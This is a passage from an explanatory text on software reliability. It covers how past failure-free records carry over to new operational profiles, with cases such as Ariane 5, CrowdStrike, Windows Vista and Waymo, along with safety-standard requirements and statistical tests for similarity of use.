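Littlewood calls it a truism that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. Xue and colleagues had data from more than three million Windows users to measure such differences with. Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft gave the public several test versions and made thousands of improvements in response to the failures found in them. Yet the measured rate of application crashes and hangs rose from one version to the next, and rose again after release.

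The explanation was that the buyers used Vista much more heavily than the testers had:

| In the first 15 days | Machines with the second test version | Machines with the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Ran none of the popular applications from outside Windows | 18% | 24% |
| Ran 1 to 3 of them | 45% | 6% |
| Ran 10 or more of them | 6% | 44% |
| Ran for less than a day in total | 30% | 8% |

(Xue and colleagues think that the 24% were mostly demonstration machines.)

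To correct for this, Xue and colleagues sorted machines into ten groups by how many applications they ran and how long they ran. They then reweighted the test machines so that each group had the same share as among buyers, a form of importance weighting. For the last test version, this reduced the error in the predicted crash rate from 48.5% to 21.9%, and the error for hangs from 50.6% to 12.6%.

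This is good evidence that differences between users caused much of the discrepancy. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft could have predicted the crash rate, because the buyers' shares came from a year of data collected after release. For Windows 7, the team had to assume that buyers would behave like those of an updated version of Vista.

Reweighting also did not work for Microsoft's own employees. Their hardware and software were too uniform (the whole Windows organisation used one antivirus product, for example), and reweighting cannot add combinations that are missing from the data. The method also leaves out any machine with less than 15 days of use, so it misses people who gave up on Vista after a day because their display didn't work.

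### Other programs on the same computer

In *Extrinsic Influence Factors in Software Reliability*, Bird, Ranganath and colleagues (2014) examined data from more than 200,000 Windows machines in early 2011. For each of 53 popular applications, they estimated how the chance of a first week without crashes varied with the machine's hardware and its other applications. A faster processor was associated with fewer crashes for 11 of the 53 applications, and more memory was for six. In the most extreme case, the odds of a crash-free week for one internet application were about 38 times lower on machines that also had another particular internet application.

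Applications often share resources, although operating systems are supposed to keep them apart. For example, installing one program may update a library that another program also uses, and the new library may expose a fault in the second program even though its user has done nothing differently. Whether the product or its operational profile has changed depends on whether the assessor counts the library as part of the program or part of its surroundings.

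Some of these correlations probably have other causes. Other applications crashed more often on computers with file-sharing programs, but Bird and colleagues suspect that the files people download with those programs cause the crashes. The study also counted any crash during the week, regardless of how long the application had run. People who use their computers heavily probably install more programs and also give each program more chances to crash.

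Testers would find it hard to reproduce this variety. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) looks at failures that users of three software ecosystems reported, and classes 70% of the problems as extremely hard to deal with in-house. The figure covers only problems that had escaped the developers' tests, so it doesn't mean that testing misses 70% of all faults.

### Demands missing from the history

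On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software compares activity on a computer with rules that the company frequently updates. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first several sets of rules had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never read the missing input. The 19 July update included a rule that specified a value for that input, so the software tried to read an input that wasn't there and crashed Windows.

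CrowdStrike had itself changed the profile by making common a demand that had never occurred before. A single test with a specific value would have revealed the fault, but more rules with wildcards would not have, however many computers received them. In an account that Intelligent Tech Channels reprinted, CrowdStrike cited its earlier successful deployments as one reason it had trusted the update. This informal proven-in-use claim failed because the new rules made a demand that the old ones had not.

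A demand can also be missing from a history because it is rare, even if the profile has not changed. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included two waypoints with the same three-letter code. The Independent reported that this situation had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the system had processed, and that the system and its backup both shut down within 20 seconds. The system had run continuously since September 2018, according to The Stack.

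If the plans were independent, 15 million successes would support a pfd of no more than about 1 in 5 million at 95% confidence. At roughly three million plans a year, that allows an average of one failure every 20 months. One failure in five years is well within this limit, so the incident doesn't show that the profile had changed or that the statistics were wrong. But the record didn't justify concluding that no such plan would ever arrive, or that the backup would help when one did.

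### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded less than a minute after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, an active one and a backup, which measured its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software. Part of this software aligned the system before launch by working out the directions of gravity and north. It assumed the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after lift-off.

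On Ariane 4, the system entered flight mode nine seconds before the planned ignition, and the alignment software kept running for 50 seconds after that. This let controllers who stopped the countdown in the last few seconds restart it without repeating the full alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. The alignment software therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

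The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be greater than 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might be too large for such conversions. They protected only four of them, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed that these had physical limits or a large margin of safety.

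On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed small enough to convert. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The backup system stopped, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

The specification required each system's computer to shut down after any error of this kind. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other system can take over, but here both systems had the same design fault. The active system sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to break it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

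The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system, so nobody tested the system on that trajectory. The supplier could have done so on the ground by turning the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The Board says this would have exposed the fault.

Engineers also simulated complete flights many times, but with software models in place of the real inertial reference systems. They had planned to include the real systems but decided against it in 1992, partly because they regarded the systems as already fully qualified. The Board found a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the software on the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

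The reuse argument failed at Premise 5, the assumption that future demands will follow the same profile as past ones. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, and no failures of this kind were overlooked, because none occurred on Ariane 4 flights. A longer record would not have helped, because the horizontal bias could not reach its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory.

The accident followed a large change in the operational profile, although Daniels and Tudor cite it as evidence that even a small change can be catastrophic. Every flight of Ariane 5 would follow the new trajectory, so the probability of a new demand was 1, and a limit based on closeness would have given no assurance. Engineers could have discovered this before the launch by comparing the two trajectories.

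The requirements had also changed, since Ariane 5 didn't need alignment after lift-off. Running the alignment function anyway would, on its own, only have wasted some of the computer's time. But leaving the software unchanged, as Premise 1 requires, kept the fault in operation. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off.

### How a good record changes use

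A program's record of failures can change how people use the program. If users respond to its failures, or to the lack of them, next year's operational profile depends partly on this year's results.

At Stanford, the operating system had a fault that gradually used up temporary disk space. The fault had existed for years, but each restart recovered the lost space, and the system restarted often enough that nobody noticed. Once it had run for ten days without a restart, users began to complain that they were short of space. By becoming more reliable, the system had created a new kind of demand, a very long session. (Ladkin's temperature sensor also depended on restarts that its new site didn't provide.)

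People may also avoid the demands that cause failures, which Xue and colleagues mention as one reason why measured reliability changes over time. Suppose the staff at Shop B learn which refunds make the billing program fail and start doing those by hand. The program's log will soon show no failures. If Shop C has the same customers and buys the program because of that log, its staff, who don't yet know which refunds to avoid, should still expect about ten failures in the first 10,000 transactions.

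A good record also encourages people to try a program on harder work. Such a record was one reason engineers reused Ariane 4's software, and it is why companies send driverless cars into new cities and people give chatbots harder tasks.

Even if the demands stay the same, people may stop checking the results. Suppose that a clerk catches 90% of a program's errors, but stops checking after a year without any. Ten times as many errors will then get through, although the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is unchanged. The log will also contain fewer of the errors, because the clerk was the one who detected them.

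Reliance can also make each failure more serious. Britain's air traffic service automated the handling of flight plans in 2004, according to The Stack. When the system failed in 2023, staff had to process plans by hand, and the rate fell from as many as 800 an hour to about 60. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) that is acceptable while people can easily take over may be too high once they no longer can.

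### People who look for failures

The formula (1 − q)^N = α assumes that demands arrive at random from a fixed profile, whereas an attacker chooses a demand because of what the program will do with it. Suppose a program fails on one demand in a billion and has handled three million demands without failing. At 95% confidence, this record supports a pfd of no more than one in a million, which is very cautious for ordinary users. But an attacker who knows which demand causes the failure can send it every time. What matters to an attacker is whether a failure region exists and how hard it is to find, not how often ordinary users enter it.

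The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in November 1988, exploited a fault of this kind. One of its targets was finger, a service that gave out information about a computer's users. Finger set aside 512 bytes for each request but didn't check the request's length. Ordinary requests were much shorter, so years of normal use had given little sign of the danger. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes let it take control of the computer.

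Attacks are not independent of one another. An attacker who fails will try something else, while one who succeeds will repeat the attack and may tell others how to do it. Testing every class of demand heavily is only a partial defence, because an attacker can also choose particular demands within a class. A program that has handled several thousand random faxes may still fail on one carefully designed to break it.

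Daniels and Tudor point out that a malicious developer could hide a feature in a program and choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to think of. The program might then work normally for many years. Ladkin's reply about hidden features is that the usual models cover them if their triggers arrive at random. That reply does not apply here, because somebody has chosen when the trigger will arrive.

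Defenders can, however, record attacks and model them as well. Many attacks are automatic and indiscriminate, such as programs that try common passwords on every computer they can reach. A company can count these, replay them against a new version of its software and see how many succeed. If attacks make up a share a of all demands and a fraction s of them succeed, the overall pfd is

(1 − a)q + as,

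where q is the pfd for ordinary demands. With a = 1%, s = 10⁻⁴ and q = 10⁻⁵, this comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But if somebody finds an attack that always works and every attacker adopts it, s becomes 1 and the pfd rises to about 0.01, roughly 900 times as high. The earlier estimate may have been perfectly accurate, but the log gave no indication of when the discovery would come.

The company could try to estimate the rate of discovery by paying experts to attack the program. If they spend 300 days without success, and each day has the same chance of success, the company can be 95% confident that they would find, on average, fewer than one working attack per 100 days. Once the program is on sale, though, 10,000 people might each spend a day attacking it, and at a rate of one discovery per 100 days they would make about 100 discoveries. Some of them may also have better tools than the experts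 had, or a stolen copy of the source code.

Records of attacks therefore mainly help predict how a program will handle more attacks of the same kind. Removing the failure region is a safer defence against new kinds of attack than estimating how often attackers will reach it. If finger had checked the length of each request, the worm's 536-byte request would have done no harm, no matter how often the worm sent it.

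## How engineers and regulators try to show that conditions are similar

A company that wants to reuse software in a safety system usually has to convince a customer, a regulator or an independent assessor that the new conditions of use resemble the old ones. Safety standards in several industries require this comparison. They differ in how close the match must be, and most leave the assessor to decide whether a particular difference matters.

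### What the standards require

Each safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508 is ten times as strict as the one below it. For functions that run continuously, the limit on dangerous failures falls from one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. For functions that act only on demand, it falls from one failure in ten demands to one in 10,000.

Under the 2010 edition, a supplier can claim that a component is proven in use if its earlier conditions of use were the same as, or "sufficiently close" to, the new ones. These conditions include anything that could trigger a design fault, such as the component's configuration, its connections to other systems and the people who operate it. Where the conditions differ, the supplier must analyse and test the effects of the difference. The standard doesn't define "sufficiently close", and Ladkin would accept only identical use.

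In the 2010 edition, Part 3, on software, refers suppliers to a clause in Part 2, which covers complete systems but excludes software. To fill this gap, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, wrote a separate technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016). It applies only to SIL 1 and SIL 2 and is much stricter about similarity. The supplier must document every combination of inputs, sequence and timing that the claim covers and that will occur in the new use, and justify that these combinations will occur with the "same relative frequency" as before. The hardware and the demand profiles must be identical.

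Nobody could meet this requirement literally for a program like the controller described earlier, which has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible trajectories. IEC suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into groups, but acknowledges that a claim could be difficult if the inputs include analogue data or a clock signal. Grouping makes the comparison possible, but somebody has to judge which inputs are alike. One of the specification's notes counts signals that the hardware generates internally, such as diagnostics, as inputs to the software. An assessor of Ladkin's temperature sensor who followed this note would have compared the error signals from the chips as well as the temperatures.

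A third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is due, and voting on Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026. The new Part 7 revises the annex on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. IEC also lists the new Part 3 as replacing both the 2010 text and the 2016 specification, so the stricter software requirements may become part of the main standard.

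The 61508 Association, an industry group, warns in its *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) that proven-in-use requirements are very demanding. The minimum evidence it lists includes hours of use, records of firmware revisions and proof that the application is "clearly comparable", a phrase the policy does not define. The end user remains responsible for the judgement, even if a supplier carries out the assessment.

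ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, allows a proven-in-use argument if the component and its conditions of use are identical to those of a product already on the road, or have a great deal in common with them. It does not specify precisely how much they must have in common, but it does set a length of record for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. At ASIL D, the supplier needs about 1.2 billion hours without an incident that could have compromised safety. This figure comes from the usual formula with a limit of one incident in a billion hours, but at 70% confidence, since ln(1/0.3) is about 1.2. At 95% confidence, the supplier would need about 3 billion hours.

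In aviation, DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, assign software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. A company that lacks the development records for its software's level can offer "product service history" as alternative evidence. It has to analyse the intended use to show that the history is relevant, and verify the software further if the past and intended operating environments differ.

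*Software Service History Report* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that DO-178B gives no guidance on which elements of the two environments to compare. DO-178C did not settle the matter. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), also written for the FAA, reports that the criteria for accepting a history are still not quantified, so applicants and authorities agree on them case by case.

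| Standard | Match required | If the uses differ |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | The same or "sufficiently close" | Analyse and test the differences |
| TS 61508-3-1 (2016) | Same frequencies, identical demand profiles and hardware | Leave the other inputs out of the claim and meet separate requirements for them |
| ISO 26262 | Identical, or a great deal in common | Analyse the effect of the changes |
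| DO-178B and DO-178C | Relevant to the intended use | Verify the software further |

### Questions for an assessor

The *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a companion to the 2002 report, gives assessors a more detailed list. Its worksheets draw on DO-178B and on practice in other industries, and have 11 questions on operation and 12 on environment.

To compare operation, assessors ask whether the software will run in the same modes and whether the new use needs functions that nobody used before. They ask whether the history includes abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, and whether the new operators will get any training the earlier ones needed. They should also check whether people used to catch the software's errors in a job that will now be automatic.

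The questions on environment mostly concern the computer's memory, speed and precision, its communication with other equipment, and how it recovers from errors. One is how much of the good record is due to the software, and how much to a computer that tolerated its faults. Another is whether the data needed for the comparison exist, since records of problems don't usually include them.

Often only a small part of a program's history passes these checks. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine software with 10,000 copies in service, only ten of them in uses similar to the new one. If each copy has run for 5,000 hours without failure, the full record of 50 million hours would support a failure rate of 6 failures per 100 million hours at 95% confidence. The ten relevant copies have run for only 50,000 hours in total, which would support a rate of 6 failures per 100,000 hours. The other 9,990 copies may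 still have helped to expose faults, because varied use exercises more of the program. But Ferrell and Ferrell note that an assessor may not be able to use the hours from those copies to calculate an error rate.

The Patriot air-defence system shows that a list of questions can miss a difference between two uses. Its designers expected it to defend against aircraft for a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia used it against missiles and left it running for days. Its clock error grew the longer it ran, and it failed to intercept an incoming Scud. Ferrell and Ferrell think that studying either the operation or the environment could have revealed the fault in Ariane 5, but that the Patriot problem would have been hard to find in advance. Comparing the longest continuous run in each use would have shown the difference, but somebody would have had to think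 of doing so.

### Decision diagrams

Mutuel and colleagues arrange such questions into decision diagrams. The assessor first checks whether the product has changed, then compares its physical connections, then the functions that are switched on and their settings, and then the data it exchanges with other systems, including their volume, rate and range. Finally, the assessor compares physical conditions such as temperature and lightning. If assessors find a difference and can't use design documents or tests to show that it is harmless, they discard the history.

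In an invented example, a cabin temperature controller has completed 10,000 flights in turboprop aircraft without a software failure, and its manufacturer wants to fit it in a business jet. A failure would make passengers uncomfortable but would not endanger anyone.

| Feature | Turboprop | Jet | What the assessor must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Main input | Backup input | Do both inputs use the same code? |
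| Functions | One cabin zone | Two zones | Is the record for one zone evidence about two? |
| Message interval | 40 ms | 100 ms | Could a late message cause a failure? |
| Cabin temperature | −30 to 50°C | −20 to 45°C | Does it matter how often each temperature occurs? |
| Running time | Restarts before each flight | May run for days | Does the program accumulate anything? |
| Crew | Often adjust the temperature by hand | Leave it on automatic | Did the old crews correct errors without reporting them? |

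Mutuel and colleagues warn that a backup input may trigger different software functions from the input it replaces, even if the two seem interchangeable. In another of their examples, a program checks for messages every 20 milliseconds and reports a fault if more than 100 milliseconds pass without one. If the sender transmits every 40 milliseconds, the program can miss one message without reporting a fault. If it transmits every 100, even a slight delay may set off a false alarm. Transmitting every 10 milliseconds could also cause trouble, because messages would arrive faster than the program collects them.

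The record for one zone might still count towards the part of the software that both aircraft use. But the manufacturer would need to know how long each function ran, and Mutuel and colleagues say such detail is extremely rare in service data. Companies also collect data on the assumption that airlines operate their aircraft in similar ways, so the records tend to leave out details that would reveal differences.

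The diagrams' test for temperature is too lenient. Mutuel and colleagues accept a variable's new range if it falls within the old one, as it does here. But suppose the cabin was above 40°C at the start of 4.5% of turboprop flights, and will be that hot at the start of 45% of a desert operator's jet flights. The share of hot starts is then ten times as large, so only 1,000 of the 10,000 flights remain relevant, and the 95% bound on the pfd rises from 0.0003 to 0.003.

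The diagrams are otherwise strict. Mutuel and colleagues find that most paths through them lead the assessor to discard the history, and they consider the approach usable at present only for level D, where failures have minor effects. They also say that nobody has defined a quantitative threshold for accepting two environments as similar. The diagrams help an assessor remember what to check, but two competent assessors could still answer the questions in the table differently.

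Mutuel and colleagues also propose a simpler approach, which treats the system largely as a black box and sets a minimum number of flight hours for each level, from one at level D to a million at level A. By the usual formula, a million hours without failure supports a failure rate no higher than about 3 in a million hours, at 95% confidence. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours, so nearly all of the assurance at level A would have to come from other evidence. The approach also does little to show whether the hours were relevant, and they say it needs more research.

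### Counting the demands

Engineers can replace some of these judgements with measurements if they log the demands in both uses. Mutuel and colleagues advise developers to plan for this by designing the product to record the conditions of each failure and the time since the last reset. To compare two operational profiles, the log must also include the demands that the program handled correctly. Often it's enough to count the demands in each class instead of storing every input, with an extra class for any that don't fit the others.

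Before installing the cabin controller in any jets, its manufacturer could record the temperatures and messages that reach the jets' existing equipment. If a class of demand occurs with probability p, the chance that n independent demands include none of that class is (1 − p)ⁿ, which has the same form as the chance of a failure-free record. A 95% chance of seeing the class at least once therefore takes about 3/p demands, or about 3,000 flights for a class that occurs on one flight in 1,000.

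Engineers who want to see every rare class need a longer log. If 50 classes each occur on one flight in 1,000, engineers will miss two or three of them on average in a log of about 3,000 flights. For a 95% chance of seeing all 50, they need about 6,900 flights, because the chance of missing each class must fall to 0.001 (0.05/50), and ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

Seeing a class once is also weak evidence of how well the program handles it. To support a pfd of 1 in 100 within a class at 95% confidence, the program must handle 299 demands of that class without failure. If the class occurs on one flight in 1,000, this takes about 299,000 flights on average.

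The formula is also valid only if demands arrive independently, but rare conditions often cluster. If severe heatwaves occur in one summer out of five, 3,000 flights in a single mild summer provide no evidence about them. The engineer has to count summers instead of flights, and would need 14 summers for a 95% chance of including a severe heatwave.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Once engineers have counts for both uses, they can compare them with a chi-squared test. They first work out how many demands of each class each log would contain if both uses had the same mix. They then calculate

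χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E,

where O is an observed count, E is the expected count, and the sum covers every class in both logs. A large total suggests that the mixes differ.

Suppose the manufacturer records 1,000 jet flights and sorts them into three classes:

| Class | Turboprop flights | Jet flights | Jet flights expected if the mix is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 938 | 948.9 |
| Hot start | 450 | 54 | 45.8 |
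| Temperature sensor fault | 50 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 3.3. With three classes, it would have to exceed 5.99 to count as evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level. If the mixes were identical, chance would produce a total at least this large about 19% of the time. The manufacturer might therefore report that the test found no significant difference between the two aircraft.

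But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the mixes are similar. Sensor faults occurred on 0.5% of turboprop flights and 0.8% of the recorded jet flights. With only eight cases, the true share on jets could be as high as 1.44% at 95% confidence, nearly three times the turboprop share. A shorter log would make a significant difference even harder to find, so a manufacturer that collected less data would be more likely to get the result it wanted.

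The test is also weakest for rare classes. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each cell, and sensor faults barely meet this minimum. Engineers often merge rarer classes to reach it, but those classes are the most likely to have large scale factors.

With enough data, on the other hand, a chi-squared test can detect real differences that are too small to matter. Suppose two chains of shops each log 10 million transactions, and refunds make up 5% of one log and 5.05% of the other. The chi-squared total is about 26, far above the threshold of 3.84 for two classes, but the scale factor is only 1.01, so the difference hardly affects the reliability claim.

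An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof used in an ordinary chi-squared test. The assessor assumes that past and future use differ too much, and accepts them as similar only if the data rule this out. The assessor must therefore decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, which a chi-squared test does not require.

The scale factor gives a principled way to set this margin. The 10,000 turboprop flights support a pfd of 0.0003. If the buyer can accept 0.0009, no class may have more than three times its old share, so the limits are 13.5% for hot starts and 1.5% for sensor faults. At 95% confidence, the jet data put these shares below about 6.7% and 1.44%, so both classes pass. If the buyer can accept only 0.0006, the limit for sensor faults is 1% and the claim fails, even though the chi-squared total is still 3.3.

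The assessor is now relying on two statements, one about the program and one about the jet flights, each with 95% confidence. The confidence that both are true is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Using 97.5% for each would restore 95% overall, but it would also raise the upper limit for sensor faults to about 1.6%, so the claim would fail even with the wider margin.

Equivalence tests need more data than it takes to see a class once. Suppose a class makes up a share p of demands, and that share hasn't changed. Engineers need about 4.4/p demands for a 90% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, that the share has tripled, and about 13/p to rule out a doubling. For sensor faults, that means about 900 flights to rule out a tripling and 2,600 to rule out a doubling. For a class that occurs on one flight in 10,000, it means about 44,000 and 130,000, which may be more flights than the buyer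 will ever make.

### Comparing richer data

Grouping demands into classes may hide important differences, so engineers may prefer to compare the original data. For a single variable, such as temperature, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They calculate the proportion of readings below each temperature for both uses and find the largest difference between the two proportions. With n independent readings from each use, a difference above about 1.36√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level.

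This test would easily have detected the change in the use of Ladkin's temperature sensor, whose share of time in extreme heat rose from about 0.1% to 17%. That gap of about 0.17 is statistically significant with about 130 independent readings from each site. But if a new kind of extreme reading makes up 0.1% of the new use, the gap may be 0.001, and the test would need about 3.7 million readings from each site to detect it. An engineer who counted such readings as a separate class would probably see one within 3,000 readings.

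To compare many variables at once, engineers can train a classifier, a program that learns to predict whether a demand came from the old use or the new one. They test it on demands it hasn't seen, half from each use. If it is right much more than half the time, the uses differ. For the cabin controller, a classifier given the time since the computer was switched on would learn to recognise jets that had been on for days. It might also learn to recognise them by the date or the aircraft's serial number, so engineers still have to decide whether the difference it found could make the controller's software fail.

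The best possible classifier for telling past demands from new ones is right with probability ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two profiles. If a classifier is right 60% of the time, d is at least 0.2. But a score of 50% doesn't show that d is zero, because a better classifier might succeed. So the test can give a lower limit on d, but not the upper limit that a safety claim needs. And if 0.1% of new demands are of a new kind and the rest follow the old profile, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.05% of the time.

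Richer tests are better for rejecting a claim of similarity than for supporting one. If a test finds a difference that could plausibly matter, the engineer can put the conditions that differ in a separate class of the operational profile and measure that class's share of use.

### Monitoring use in service

Engineers can keep comparing the profiles after the software goes into service. Suppose the manufacturer counts sensor faults in every block of 1,000 jet flights and expects five. If it investigates whenever a block contains ten or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of blocks, and if the fault rate doubles, it will have about a 54% chance per block of noticing. If it waits for 12, false alarms fall to about 0.5% of blocks, but the chance of noticing a doubling falls to 30% per block, so noticing it would take more than 3,000 flights on average.

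Reporting delays add to this, since airlines typically send failure data to suppliers in monthly batches, according to Mutuel and colleagues. The manufacturer should also decide beforehand how it will respond to an alarm, such as with further tests or a temporary ban on some kinds of flight. Otherwise it may explain the change away once the product is in use and withdrawing it has become expensive.

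Monitoring works best when use changes gradually and a few failures, such as a cabin getting too warm, are tolerable. It gives little protection against a new demand that causes a disaster the first time it occurs. A monitor on Ariane 5 could have detected that the horizontal bias had left its old range, but only seconds before the rocket broke up.

### Restricting use to what the record covers

If the manufacturer can't show that the new use is similar, it can try to restrict that use to make it similar. It might let the controller work only on flights that begin with a cabin temperature below 40°C, and have the crew set the temperature by hand on the others. The record contains 9,550 flights that began below 40°C. If the jet has the same mix of these flights, the bound is 3/9,550, or about 0.0003, almost the same as before.

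If the permitted conditions made up a share r of the old use, and the mix within them stays the same, the scale factor is 1/r. Restricting use to conditions that made up 10% of the record leaves a tenth of the evidence. The ten relevant copies out of 10,000 give a scale factor of 1,000.

The main drawback of such a restriction is that the product does less. For an operator with hot starts on 5% of flights, this is a minor nuisance, but in the desert it would rule out the controller on 45% of flights, when passengers most need cooling. There must also be a safe alternative for demands outside the permitted range. This is easier to provide for a reactor, which can shut down, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in flight.

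Some restrictions cause little disruption. Restarting the Patriot system every few hours would have kept its clock error small, though it would have left short gaps in the defence. Ferrell and Ferrell also describe "wrappers", software placed around an old program to block functions that the new use doesn't need and to check incoming values. But they warn that such protection can make a system more complicated and so less safe. The wrapper is also new code with no record of past use.

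A restriction on how software is used keeps conditions similar only if people follow it. Suppose that on 5% of jet flights the controller would still be running from the day before, which never happened on turboprops. The manufacturer therefore tells crews to restart it before every flight. If they forget on a fraction m of those flights, the added risk is up to 0.05m. To keep this below 1 in 10,000, crews can miss the restart on no more than 1 in 500 of those flights. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 such flights without a missed restart. An automatic restart would probably be more reliable, but it would change the product.

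Above all, engineers have to know which conditions to exclude. If they don't realise that a program receives GPS signals, they won't shield it from jamming. Checking each input against its permitted range can miss dangerous combinations of valid inputs. The flight plan that shut down Britain's air traffic system contained two waypoint codes that were each valid, but the system failed because they were identical. A filter could instead reject every demand that doesn't exactly match one in the record, but if a program never receives the same demand twice, the filter would block all of them.

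## Driverless cars: what miles driven in one place show about another

Companies that run driverless taxis already restrict each service to an operational design domain that they think the cars can handle, and widen it in stages. The cars also record where and when they drive, so engineers know their past operational profile much better than that of most software.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the most complete public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (roughly 180 instead of 1,020, whoever was at fault), and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

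### Why miles are not alike

A mile is a convenient unit of use, but some miles are much more dangerous than others. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on the surface streets of Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. A national average is about three times the rate in Boston and a third of the rate in Memphis. Across 50 large urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

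Crash rates also vary by hour. Only 1.5% of human driving takes place between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash rates in those hours are two to six times the average, depending on the city and the day. Taxis are busy at night, and the share of miles driven overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with the average human mile would therefore make them look worse than they are.

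### Adjusting the human benchmark

To make the comparison fairer, researchers at Waymo work out how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as the cars. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide driving into slices. If slice s makes up a share wₛ of Waymo's miles, and human drivers crash at a rate hₛ in that slice, the adjusted benchmark is

Σ wₛhₛ.

This is the same kind of sum as for a program's pfd under a new profile. The slices are squares of the map, each about 1.27 square kilometres. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, a factor of 1.38, because Waymo's cars did more of their driving in dangerous parts of the city than human drivers did. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles. If a fleet had two such crashes per million miles in San Francisco,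 its crash rate would be 66% below the human rate before the adjustment and 75% below it after.

For San Francisco, Chen and colleagues also made a separate adjustment for time of day, using human traffic data from 2016:

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
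| 9 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3.30 p.m. to 6.30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6.30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

This raised the benchmark by only 7%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later had enough data to match place, day and hour together. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, they found that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on the kind of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%.

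The headline figure for 271.3 million miles is adjusted only for place, because the traffic data behind it are annual averages. Neither method can adjust for differences within a slice. For example, two streets in the same square may have very different crash rates, and the cars may mostly use one of them.

Waymo employees carried out these analyses, but an independent study supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68% fewer of them than for human drivers. The results varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

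Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. IIHS's result may differ partly because it included crashes that only damaged property. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police agencies send few or none of these to the state's database, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. An assessor comparing cities must therefore check how each one counts crashes as well as how people drive there.

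### From past cities to the next one

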